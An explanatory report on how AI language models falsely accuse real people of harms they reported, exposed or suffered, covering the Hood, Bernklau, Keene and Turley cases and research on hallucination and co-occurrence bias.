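# False associations between people and the harms they study, report or oppose in AI language models

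## How a language model comes to make claims about a named person

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. They sometimes output false accusations against real people, some of whom had reported, studied or exposed the wrongdoing they were accused of. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) recounts how Copilot presented the German court reporter Martin Bernklau as a convicted child abuser after he had covered abuse trials for years. Did his reporting lead to the accusation, and if so, how?

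### From a corpus to a sentence about a person

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with code that uses them to compute which word is likely to come next in a text. Developers arrive at the numbers by training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes the procedure with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned". At the start the model fills the gap more or less at random. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, and after millions of sentences "right", "around" and "back" have become probable and most other words improbable. According to OpenAI the model keeps no copy of the sentences, only their effect on the weights. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, but "word" will do here.)

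Developers train language models on a body of text called the training corpus. According to OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, its datasets contain trillions of tokens from public web pages, material from partners, text from users and trainers, and synthetic data. The company filters out sites that aggregate personal data but acknowledges that some personal information may remain. Such a filter is unlikely to remove an ordinary newspaper article with a byline.

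A language model learns to predict words in a stage that OpenAI calls pre-training. In a later stage, post-training, developers make the model safer and easier to use. Among other things, they train it to decline requests for private or sensitive information about individuals.

Now take an invented reporter, Ilse Varnholt, who covered the trial of an accountant for embezzling money from a hospital. A user asks the chatbot who she is. The program computes a probability for every possible first word of an answer, picks one, adds it to the text and computes again. If q is the question and w₁, w₂ and so on are the words of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

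P(w₁ … wₙ | q) = P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The model consults no record of Ilse Varnholt's life as it generates each word. After "Ilse Varnholt is a", the word "journalist" may be far more probable than "accountant", so the answer starts correctly. But if the model produces the words "who was convicted of", the next word almost has to be the name of a crime, and the words after that will tend to supply a matching court, date and sentence. The model also does not always pick the most probable word, so the same question can produce an accurate answer one day and an accusation the next. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked three times for Kalai's birthday, gave three different wrong dates, although the prompt had requested an answer only if the model knew it.

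Kalai and colleagues' mathematical argument for why errors occur applies to any model that developers fit to the distribution of language, whatever order the words come out in. They don't blame the errors on producing one word at a time, which human speakers also do.

### Facts as triples

A compact way to write down a fact is as a triple of subject, relation and object. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, use this format to feed facts to models, with a vertical bar between the parts. The Varnholt case contains two true triples:

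- Varnholt | reported on | the embezzlement
- the accountant | committed | the embezzlement

The accusation is a third:

- Varnholt | committed | the embezzlement

The false triple differs from the triple about her reporting only in its relation, and from the triple about the accountant only in its subject. The error can therefore be described as either a wrong relation or a wrong person. A single true newspaper article contains all the parts of the false triple. Counting which names and words appear together (their co-occurrence) cannot distinguish "reported on" from "committed", because the count leaves out the relation.

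News writing makes a reporter's relation to the events easy to miss. The article will state several times, in several ways, that the accountant took the money, but it may never state that Varnholt reported on it. Her name appears at the top, and readers know from newspaper conventions that a name there is the reporter's.

### Trained-in knowledge and retrieval

A chatbot can reach an answer about Varnholt by two routes. It can rely on trained-in knowledge, meaning whatever the weights make probable without looking anything up. Or it can use retrieval: software searches the web or a document collection, puts the text it finds into the prompt, and the model reads that text before it answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the two as formulas, where a is the answer, q the question, θ the weights, and d a document from the collection D:

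- from the model alone: P(a | q) = P_θ(a | q)
- with retrieval: P(a | q, D) = Σ_d P_θ(a | q, d) × P_ret(d | q, D)

In the formula for retrieval, P_ret is the probability that the search fetches a given document, and P_θ(a | q, d) is the probability that the model produces the answer after reading it. The search may fetch a page about somebody else, or the model may misread a good page. Both errors can happen even when the corpus contained nothing about Varnholt.

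Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a question-answering system of this kind and sorted its errors into sixteen types by the stage that caused them. In one example close to the present subject, the system was asked what sentences two defendants, Q. Ruiz and M. Ward, had received. The correct answer was five years for Ruiz and four for Ward. The system gave Ward's sentence correctly but, instead of giving Ruiz's, stated that Ruiz could appeal "this judgment" within 30 days. Leung and colleagues attributed the error to the model treating facts about two defendants as related and combining them. In another example, software had cut documents into pieces before the search, and the search missed a passage on typhoons because it referred to "the country" without naming the Philippines. A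 court report could be cut in a similar way, leaving the byline and the crime in one piece and the defendant's name in the next.

Language models sometimes misstate a relation even when the prompt gives it correctly, so a lack of correct information cannot explain these mistakes. Kochelka and colleagues gave nine models sets of triples, mostly about Czech and Slovak matters, and had them write the triples out as sentences in four languages. An AI judge then labelled the mistakes. The largest models reversed the direction of a relation in 0.4 to 0.8% of outputs, and the smallest did so in 2.6 to 2.9%. Stating the wrong relation between the right entities, which is closer to writing "committed" for "reported on", occurred in 0.7 to 1.3% of outputs for the largest models and 4.1 to 6.1% for the smallest. These figures are rough, because a different AI judge produced different ones, and Kochelka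 and colleagues treat the error labels as less stable than their overall scores. The triples were also not accusations.

News is harder for language models to handle than single triples. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports research by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, in which assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time. That figure covers every kind of misrepresentation, and false accusations may be a very small part of it.

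On balance, retrieval seems to reduce errors. In 2025 OpenAI tested seven of its models, all since superseded, on FActScore, a benchmark that checks the individual claims in generated biographies. With web browsing off, error rates ranged from 3.7% to 37.7%. OpenAI reported rates of 1.0% to 5.7% with browsing on for five of the seven models.

The two routes also mix, because the same weights store trained-in knowledge and process the input. When Kochelka and colleagues gave Llama 4 Scout a deliberately false date for the Battle of White Mountain, 2013, it wrote the historical year, 1620, despite instructions to keep to the input. In principle, a strong association between a reporter and a crime could similarly distort how a model interprets an accurate article. On average, though, false inputs lowered faithfulness scores by only about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. *Understanding the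 Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes the interaction as underexplored, and nobody appears to have measured it for accusations.

If a model makes a false accusation by misreading a page it has just fetched, the error is not evidence about the training corpus and does not support a theory about how often a name and a crime appear together there. Published explanations tend not to rule this out. Simon Thorne, the computing lecturer who wrote the Nieman Lab piece, attributed the Bernklau error to word statistics in training text, which "presumably" included Bernklau's articles. However, The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reproduces a later answer with links, which show that Copilot also had access to the web, so the error could have arisen either way.

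### Hallucination, false association and role reversal

Researchers call a model's statement a hallucination when it is fluent and plausible but false or unsupported. There is some dispute about what standard to judge it by. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) describe a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" and, when a user asks where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply contradicts the passage but is true in the real world. They propose fixing three things before judging any output: a reference world that settles what is true, the part of it that the model can see, and a rule for conflicts between sources. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false in that reference world.

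When the concern is harm to the person accused, a chatbot's claim should be judged against the facts rather than against its source. If a web page libels Varnholt, a chatbot can summarise the page accurately and still say something false about a living person. A false association is therefore a model's untrue statement or implication that links a real person to a harm, wherever the model got it. The definition includes implications because a chatbot can do damage without stating a charge, for instance by listing Varnholt among "people involved in the hospital embezzlement scandal" without mentioning her role.

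Role reversal is the false association in which a person who reported, studied, opposed or suffered a harm comes out as its perpetrator. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* describes the Bernklau error in these terms, as a confusion of the accused with the reporter. Three other errors can produce an accusation that looks much the same from outside:

| Kind of error | What is true | What the model outputs |
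|---|---|---|
| Role reversal | Varnholt covered the trial of an accountant who embezzled money from a hospital. | Varnholt embezzled money from a hospital. |
| Confusion of namesakes | A dentist in another town, whose name is also Ilse Varnholt, evaded tax. | The reporter Ilse Varnholt evaded tax. |
| Blending of unrelated facts | Varnholt lives on a street where a stranger once burned down a warehouse. | Varnholt burned down a warehouse on her street. |
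| Pure invention | Nobody did anything of the kind. | Varnholt paid a fine in 2011 for forging a driving licence. |

Researchers have studied confusion between namesakes as a separate problem. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) collected 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by an average of 4.6 entries, and showed that models combine true claims about different people with the same name into a biography that fits none of them. *AmbigDocs* (2024) calls the equivalent failure with retrieved documents a "merged answer". A fairly direct remedy is to establish who the person is before gathering anything about them. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that compiles an expert's public work into instructions for AI agents, uses one web search and one model call to check whether a name is ambiguous, and if it is, asks the user to choose or stops. Such a check would not prevent role reversal,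 because every page about the embezzlement trial that names Varnholt is about the right Varnholt.

In blending, unlike role reversal, the person had no part in the matter, as a reporter or otherwise. The distinction is not always clear. For example, if Varnholt's newspaper printed the warehouse story beside one of hers, it is debatable whether she has any connection to the fire.

Pure invention is the error that theory explains best. Kalai and colleagues divide the plausible statements of some type into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They then use the model as a judge, on a test made up half of true statements and half of random errors: a statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Write m for the share that the model misjudges on this test and δ for a calibration error that is usually small after pre-training. The rate at which the model generates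 false statements then satisfies

error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

For a birthday there is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and a model that cannot tell true dates from false ones will mostly output false ones. A corollary is that if a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The result assumes an error-free corpus, so a model could accuse Varnholt of something even if no one ever had. Post-training could in principle teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and none for admitting ignorance, so developers who optimise for them reward guessing.

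Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that facts which appear rarely in the training corpus barely change a model's weights, so the model tends to fall back on whatever is common in similar text. In their example, a model describes a specific person from eighteenth-century France as a peasant.

Neither account predicts that the model will falsely accuse a person of the crime they wrote about, and this match distinguishes role reversal from a guess. Sorting errors by the harm they cause obscures the distinction. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) classes two well-known ChatGPT errors as defamation. In one, ChatGPT accused a professor of sexual misconduct, citing an article that does not exist. In the other, it accused a mayor of bribery in a real case where he had been the whistleblower,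 reversing his role.

Classifying a new accusation requires looking for a real event behind it. A match in the type of crime is only weak evidence that the model drew on such an event. Embezzlement, for example, is common, and a model might accuse any reporter of it by chance. But if the output also gets the hospital, the year and the sum right, and only the culprit wrong, it is very unlikely that the model invented the story.

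## Cases in which people were accused of the wrongs they reported or exposed

### Brian Hood and ChatGPT

In early 2023 ChatGPT was producing an account of an Australian bribery scandal that was largely correct but wrongly named Brian Hood as a culprit. Note Printing Australia and Securency, two banknote companies that were subsidiaries of the country's central bank, the Reserve Bank of Australia, had bribed foreign officials. Crikey, an Australian news site, gives the period as 1999 to 2004 and the countries as Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam and Nepal. Prosecutors charged several executives, but not Hood, and the companies paid $21 million in fines. According to The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*, Hood was chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia in 2005 when he discovered the bribes. He reported them and later testified for the prosecution.

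By 2023 Hood was mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne. Prakash's *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery* (2023) reports that his constituents began telling him what ChatGPT was producing about him. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT is 'so wildly incorrect' that an Australian whistleblower is suing it* describes a version in which Hood had pleaded guilty in 2012 and gone to prison for two and a half years. His lawyers' list of false statements included a claim that he had authorised payments to an arms dealer to win a contract with the Malaysian government. The Washington Post's *ChatGPT falsely told voters their mayor was jailed for bribery* (2023) includes some of the statements on the list. Hood told The Courier that the answers ran to five or six paragraphs, and that some paragraphs were correct in every name, date and place but were followed by the claim that he had been sentenced to prison.

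Hood also told The Washington Post that nobody had ever suggested he was complicit. If he is right, the model put the accusation together from material that, at worst, left his role unclear, rather than copying it from a libellous web page.

The error did not appear every time. PC Gamer reported that ChatGPT was still giving the false account, but Crikey could not reproduce it. When Crikey asked about Hood, ChatGPT said it had no information connecting him with Note Printing Australia or the scandal. That was also wrong, though very unlikely to have harmed him. Someone who asked only once and got this answer would have concluded that there was no problem.

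In Victoria, a person who wants to sue for defamation must first send the publisher a "concerns notice" and wait 28 days. Hood's lawyers sent theirs to OpenAI on 21 March 2023. According to Hood, the company ignored it, then replied aggressively after several reminders and relied on a small accuracy disclaimer on its website. O'Brien Solicitors, an Australian law firm, says OpenAI also argued that it had not authored the statement, because a user's prompt had triggered it, and that users were responsible for checking what they read. OpenAI did change ChatGPT. The newer version began to describe Hood's role correctly, and the older one returned an error message when users asked about his past.

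Hood did not pursue the case further, mainly because a trial would have cost him tens of thousands of dollars. The correction had also reduced the damages he could hope for. He told the Sydney Morning Herald, in remarks that Gizmodo Australia reprinted, that it was arguable how many people had read the false statements. Wilding describes the same obstacle in *Test case tanks*, a comment for the University of Technology Sydney, explaining that a claimant has to prove that the statement reached people other than the user who typed the question.

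Reports disagree about whether Hood sued OpenAI. Panichi (2024), in *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case*, wrote that OpenAI had settled a lawsuit and that Hood's lawyer had confirmed the company had agreed to remove the incorrect content. Hood told the Herald, "I did not launch court action." Both accounts could be broadly right if the two sides settled before anyone filed a claim. Either way, no court examined how the error arose.

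OpenAI does not seem to have published a diagnosis either. The Washington Post consulted two computer scientists, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford and Michael Schlichtkrull of Cambridge, who explained why language models produce plausible falsehoods in general but did not offer a cause for this one. Retrieval is an unlikely cause, because the standard ChatGPT of early 2023 answered without searching the web. Later that year, OpenAI was still describing browsing as something the technology could be taught, according to The New York Times' *What Can You Do When A.I. Lies About You?* (2023).

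Hood's case is therefore the best evidence among the known cases that a model's training alone can produce a role reversal, without a search engine. It is weaker evidence that co-occurrence caused the reversal. Hood's name appears near "bribery" in many articles, but he was also a senior employee of a company whose executives faced charges, and his job alone might have led a model to describe him as one of them.

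### Martin Bernklau and Copilot

The German reporter Martin Bernklau had covered trials in Tübingen, in south-west Germany, for decades, and by 2024 he was also running a culture blog. His only connection with the crimes was that he wrote about them. The video-translation company alugha has published an English transcript of a German television report in which he describes what happened. An advertisement drew his attention to Copilot, and he wanted to see how it handled his articles, so he typed in only his name and his town.

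One Copilot answer described Martin Bernklau as a 54-year-old who had been charged with abusing children and wards. heise online quotes it as stating that he had confessed in court and felt ashamed. Another answer described him as a 37-year-old drug addict with a criminal record who had escaped from custody and taken hostages. Others described him as a violent criminal or as an undertaker who exploited grieving women. When Bernklau asked whether he really was a convicted father, Copilot answered that he was and added that it was unfortunate that someone with such a past had a family. It also gave his real address and telephone number, with directions to his home.

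Copilot described Bernklau as both 54 and 37 years old. The ages probably belonged to defendants, which would mean that Copilot had attached his name to descriptions of several people. Bernklau recognised the descriptions. "They were all court cases I wrote about," he says in Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick's *AI hallucinations caused artificial intelligence to falsely describe these people as criminals* (2024).

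Copilot also named Bernklau as the author of *Totmacher*, a play about the mass murderer Fritz Haarmann, when he had only written about the play on his blog, according to The Register's *Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he covered* (2024). Writing a play is not a harm, so this is not a false association of the kind this report covers. But Copilot again attributed to Bernklau something he had only written about, which suggests that the error may not be limited to crime.

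Bernklau then tested Copilot by entering the name of a criminal judge he knew, again with the town. Copilot named the judge as the perpetrator in a case the judge had decided a few weeks earlier, when he convicted a psychotherapist of sexual abuse. heise online had warned that the error could affect judges and lawyers as well as reporters. This appears to be an example, although Bernklau is the only source for it. The error would have gone unnoticed if he had not entered that name. Simon Thorne, whose explanation of the Bernklau case appeared in Nieman Lab, told Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick that he expects there are a great many such errors that nobody has discovered yet.

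If Bernklau described the test accurately, Copilot most likely retrieved information about the judge's case from the web rather than relying on its training data. The judgment was only a few weeks old, and developers usually finish collecting a training corpus months before they release a model. This is not certain, because the corpus might have included coverage of the earlier investigation. Bernd Korz, the head of alugha and a guest on the television programme, also described Copilot as a combination of Bing search results and ChatGPT.

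Microsoft could have settled whether the accusations against Bernklau came from the training corpus, as Thorne supposes, or from retrieval, but it told The Register only that it had investigated the report and taken action. Companies rarely say more than that, though Meta did give a one-sentence explanation for a false claim about the Dutch politician Marietje Schaake. The cause of the Bernklau error can therefore only be inferred. Copilot probably used retrieval for at least some of the answers, but nobody has shown whether retrieval produced the original ones.

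Bernklau filed a criminal complaint over the accusations, but the public prosecutor's office rejected it twice because, The Decoder reports, no real person had authored them. A data protection officer in Bavaria obtained a promise from Microsoft to delete the false content, which disappeared for three days and then came back. Bernklau had hesitated to go to the press because coverage would repeat the slander and make his face known, but he now did so as a last resort. His lawyer sent Microsoft a cease-and-desist demand, to which he says the company did not react. The lawyer also told him that a lawsuit could take years to reach court, would be very expensive and might bring him nothing.

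Later in 2024 Bernklau reported that Copilot and ChatGPT had blocked his name completely. He believed the companies did this because they could not remove the false information from their models. The block on Copilot was not total, or did not apply everywhere. On 22 September 2024 a user in the United States asked Copilot about him and received an answer that described the accusations and said they were false. Thorne thought this was an automatic response that Microsoft had set up. Copilot may instead have retrieved an accurate account from press coverage of the error, since The Decoder had received a similar answer that drew on the television report.

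In May 2026 the German broadcaster DW returned to the case in *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026), which describes a retired journalist whose story matches Bernklau's but does not name him. The article reports that his attempt to take legal action initially failed.

### James Keene and Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries its software generates above ordinary search results, certainly use retrieval. James Keene, an American author and television producer, is suing Google over several of them. This report takes the wording of those Overviews from his allegations, which no court has yet tested.

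Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the court's summary of Keene's criminal past. He pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to work as an FBI informant in prison and gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. The courts convicted Hall, and Keene had his conviction expunged. His memoir about these events became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

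The 2025 searches did not ask about crime. Three of the four disputed Overviews from that year allegedly appeared after a search for Keene's net worth, and the other after a search asking whether he was still alive. On 14 October 2026 Keene filed an amended complaint with further examples, which Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarises. The main statements look like this beside the nearest true fact:

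| Date | What the Overview allegedly stated | Nearest fact |
|---|---|---|
| May to June 2025 | Keene is serving life without parole for multiple convictions. | Hall received a sentence of life without parole. |
| May to June 2025 | Keene is serving life without parole for murdering three women. | Investigators suspected Hall of several murders, but his conviction was for kidnapping. |
| May to June 2025 | Keene has a conviction for drug trafficking. | Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy. |
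| June 2025, and again on 15 June 2026 | Keene is serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. | Hall has served his sentence at Butner. |
| 8 July 2026 | Keene was a successful dealer in drugs and guns. | Keene had a drug conviction and says he never sold guns. |
| 27 September 2026 | Keene is a former drug kingpin. | Keene had a drug conviction and denies having been a kingpin. |
| 28 September 2026 | Keene received ten years in 1996 for a conspiracy involving marijuana and weapons. | Keene received ten years for a drug conspiracy and says he never faced a weapons charge. |

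The statements that Keene received a life sentence fit role reversal well, because they assign him the punishment of the man he helped to expose, in one case including the same prison. The statements about guns and kingpins instead exaggerate Keene's own record. His case is also less clear than Bernklau's because Keene had himself been convicted. A model can more easily confuse which of two convicted men received a life sentence than mistake a reporter for a criminal.

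Each of the 2025 Overviews cited and linked to a Wikipedia page, but according to Keene the page did not contain the false statements. If so, the model introduced the error when it wrote the summary. It may have misread a passage about Hall, or an association in its weights may have led it to distort accurate text. Keene says that Google apologised and attributed the statements to an unknown error by its AI.

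On 14 September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin, of the federal court for northern Illinois, allowed Keene's case to proceed over three of the four statements from 2025, but not over the fourth, about drug trafficking, which is the closest to Keene's real record. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at this stage must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what the Overviews contained.

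Google argued that every Overview carries a disclaimer warning of possible mistakes. Keene's lawyer had run test searches and reported seeing no disclaimer, and Durkin left that dispute for later. Google also argued that users could have checked the linked article. Durkin replied that many would see no reason to, and that a citation suggests the summary reflects its source. He distinguished the case from radio host Mark Walters's unsuccessful suit against OpenAI, in which the reader was a journalist who already knew that ChatGPT could make things up.

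Because the court treats Keene as a limited public figure, he must still meet the difficult standard of proving "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He relies on his complaints to the company, which he says began on 27 May 2025. He alleges that Google failed to take reasonable steps over the following seventeen months, and that the statement about Butner reappeared a year after he first objected to it. The amount he wants is unclear. He asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page of the amended complaint, but for "$250.000.000", with full stops instead of commas, in a later passage. Google had not responded to the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it on 15 October.

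### Michael Trkulja and an older kind of search

Search engines linked people to crimes committed by others well before chatbots did. In 2004 a gunman shot Michael Trkulja in a Melbourne restaurant, and the police never solved the crime. Google searches later displayed Trkulja's photograph among pictures of the city's gangland figures. He sued, and in 2012 a jury in the Supreme Court of Victoria found Google liable. The court awarded him A$200,000.

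Trkulja then brought a second claim over other search results. Google persuaded a lower court to stop it, but in *Trkulja v Google LLC* (2018) the High Court of Australia allowed it to go ahead. The judges held that at least some of the results could lead an ordinary person to think that Trkulja had some association with the Melbourne underworld. They did not decide whether Google had defamed him.

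Google's software had placed Trkulja's picture beside pictures of criminals without writing anything about him, and a viewer could conclude that he was a criminal too. This was a false association by implication, and its subject was the victim of a violent crime. The cause is much easier to understand than in a language model. A search engine matches a query to pages that contain the same words, regardless of who did what, and a page about Melbourne crime may well name both the criminals and their victims. It is less clear whether a language model makes its mistakes for the same reason, since it processes whole sentences and can often state the relation correctly.

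### Accusations with a different origin

People are also accused of crimes that they never reported or opposed. In 2023 Jeffery Battle, who works in aerospace education, sued Microsoft over its Bing chatbot. The New York Times, which does not name him, summarises his claim that the chatbot had merged his biography with that of a convicted terrorist who had a similar name. Battle had not written about the terrorist, and the error presumably happened because of the similar names.

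Bing's chatbot used web search, and it probably found pages about both men and combined them. This inference is fairly safe because the false details match the record of a real person with nearly the same name, but nobody has officially confirmed it. Microsoft declined to comment on the lawsuit, and in October 2024 a federal court in Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration, a private procedure that seldom produces a public finding.

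In a similar case involving companies, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for AI Overviews that falsely linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. According to Moody's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), the court found that the AI had confused the publishers with other firms that really were dubious, and had drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. Neither Hood nor Bernklau obtained as full a finding about the errors concerning them, although this one does not explain why the software confused the companies.

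The accusation against the American law professor Jonathan Turley was not based on any real event. In 2023 another law professor, Eugene Volokh, asked ChatGPT for examples of sexual harassment by professors at American law schools. ChatGPT named Turley and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Turley had never taken the trip on which the harassment supposedly happened, and he did not work at the university where ChatGPT placed him. The prompt may have contributed, since Volokh asked for culprits, while Bernklau had typed only a name and a town. As with Hood, ChatGPT was answering without a web search. OpenAI responded with a general statement about improving accuracy and did not explain the error. ChatGPT probably invented the accusation, since neither the event nor the cited source existed.

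Turley described the experience in an op-ed. Clayton Utz's *It's not a lie, says generative AI* recounts that when The Washington Post later put the same question to Bing, the chatbot repeated the accusation and cited that op-ed as evidence. Unlike ChatGPT, Bing had a real document to work from. It contained Turley's name and the accusation, but he had written it to say that the accusation was false.

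## Co-occurrence and how it differs from knowing a fact

A program that only counted words could not distinguish Turley's op-ed or Bernklau's court reports from reports that the writers themselves had been convicted of crimes. Language models can do more than count words, but word counts still predict many of their correct answers and some of their errors.

### Measuring co-occurrence

Take a corpus of N documents. Write n(x) for the number of documents that contain a word or name x, and n(x, y) for the number that contain both x and y. This second number is the co-occurrence count. Two other measures build on it:

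- conditional probability, the share of the documents with x that also contain y: P(y | x) = n(x, y) / n(x)
- pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares that share with the share of all documents that contain y: PMI(x, y) = log₂ [P(y | x) / P(y)], where P(y) = n(y) / N

A PMI of 0 means that x and y appear together as often as they would by chance. Each additional bit doubles how often they appear together relative to chance.

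Suppose that a corpus has 1,000,000 documents and that 10,000 of them contain the word "convicted", so P("convicted") is 0.01. The invented reporter Ilse Varnholt's name is in 500 documents. By chance about five of those would contain "convicted", but she covers the courts, so 400 do. The conditional probability is 400/500 = 0.8, and the PMI is log₂(0.8/0.01) = log₂ 80, or about 6.3 bits. A defendant with the same counts gets the same score. Two more invented people show how the measures can disagree:

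| Person | Documents with the name | Of these, with "convicted" | Conditional probability | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varnholt, a court reporter | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 6.3 |
| A defendant in several trials | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 6.3 |
| A politician who often discusses crime | 50,000 | 2,000 | 0.04 | 2.0 |
| A witness in one trial | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 6.6 |

The politician has by far the highest count and the lowest PMI. The witness has the highest PMI, based on a single document, which shows why PMI is unreliable for rare names. No measure in the table distinguishes Varnholt from the defendant.

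Counting co-occurrences within sentences instead of whole documents would help a little in Varnholt's case, because the byline is separate from the text, while the defendant's name often appears in the same sentence as "convicted". It would help much less with a whistleblower such as Brian Hood, because a sentence saying he reported bribery contains both his name and "bribery". Most of the studies below count within whole documents, partly because this takes less computing.

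A language model also uses word order, so it can in principle distinguish "Varnholt reported on" from "Varnholt committed". This does not establish how much it uses that ability when it recalls a fact.

### Errors that favour the more frequent word

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, define "co-occurrence bias" as a model's tendency to prefer a word that often appears with the subject over the correct answer. They looked for it in GPT-Neo and GPT-J, open models that imitate the design of GPT-3 and have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters. These models are now small and old, but their training corpus, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public, so Kang and Choi could count how often words appeared together in it.

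The questions came from LAMA, a collection of facts stored as triples. The version they used covers 41 relations. For each fact the model had to complete a sentence such as "The capital of Canada is". Kang and Choi then compared the model's answer with the number of documents in the Pile that contained both the subject and each possible object. Here are some of GPT-J's failures, with the counts in brackets:

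| Sentence to complete | Correct answer | GPT-J's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Mitchell was born in | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Yutaka Abe died in | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| Bell Labs is owned by | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |
| *La Promesse* was created in | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |

The counts are rough. Many men are named Tim Mitchell, so some of the 246 documents may be about a different one. "La promesse" is ordinary French for "the promise", so a page can contain both the phrase and "France" without referring to the film.

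In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the word it produced co-occurred with the subject more often than the correct answer did. This share was 0% when the correct answer appeared in every document that mentioned the subject, and 95% in the rarest group, where the correct answer appeared in about 1% of those documents.

Part of this gradient is arithmetic, because no word can have a higher count than a correct answer that appears in every one of the subject's documents, while many wrong words will if the correct answer appears in hardly any. Kang and Choi do not report how often a random plausible guess would have had a higher count than the correct answer. However, GPT-J's wrong answers in the rarest group appeared on average in 26% of the subject's documents, much more than one would expect from random guesses. The bias therefore seems real, although the 95% figure probably exaggerates it. In 62% of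 all errors, the model's choice did not have the higher count, so co-occurrence bias cannot be the whole explanation.

Training produces this bias because co-occurrence is usually a good guide to the right answer. Kang and Choi tested a simple program that always chose the object that co-occurred most often with the subject, from a list of objects that fitted the relation. It got about 60% of the facts right, roughly as many as GPT-J did with the same list.

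Larger models answered more questions correctly, and so did models after finetuning, which is further training on a smaller set of texts, but accuracy remained lower for pairs that rarely co-occurred. Finetuning on a set without the most biased examples did not help with facts outside that set. Kang and Choi found the same correlation in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using counts from the Pile as a stand-in because OpenAI had not published those models' training data.

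### Learning the words without learning the fact

A model can also give the right answer without having learned the fact in a form it can use. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) showed this in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* by teaching models 20 pairs of invented facts, which could not have been in any corpus. One pair was that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and that Copperton is famous for its lion.

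They wrote the facts out in two ways. Narrative text stated each fact directly, in ten different wordings. Indirect text, which they call "referencing" text, connected the subject and the answer only through a temporary label. They illustrate this with the real fact that Paris is the capital of France, writing that London is red, Paris is green, Rome is blue, and the capital of France is green. Paris appears with France no more often than London or Rome does, so the model has to use the colour, not word counts, to connect them.

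Zhang and colleagues finetuned versions of LLaMA 3 and Gemma, two families of open models, on one text or the other. They then measured two ratios of probabilities:

- comparison ratio = p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p(another city | "The capital city of Andoria is")
- negation ratio = p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

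Both ratios should be well above 1 in a model that has learned the fact. If the model has learned only which words go together, the comparison ratio will still be high, but the negation ratio will be close to 1, because adding "not" leaves the other words unchanged. The models trained on narrative text showed this pattern. They had become likely to output "Copperton" after a sentence about Andoria's capital, whether or not the sentence was negated.

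A general difficulty with "not" is unlikely to be the main reason, because the same models responded to the word after training on the indirect text.

Questions that required some reasoning produced a similar difference. These are the accuracies for the version of LLaMA 3 with 8 billion parameters:

| Task | Example | Narrative text | Indirect text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
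| Multiple choice | The same, with options | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reverse question | Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Indirect reasoning | Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two-step reasoning | Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

Anyone who had asked only direct questions would have concluded that both models knew the facts perfectly.

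Zhang and colleagues also tested where the models stored what they had learned. These models, called transformers, process text through a stack of layers. The researchers reset some layers to their values from before finetuning and checked which abilities disappeared. After training on narrative text, answering direct questions depended mainly on the middle layers, and resetting those did not affect the reasoning tasks. Answering multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third of the layers after either kind of training. After training on indirect text, answering direct questions also depended on the lowest third. The models therefore seem to store word statistics and usable factual associations largely in different places.

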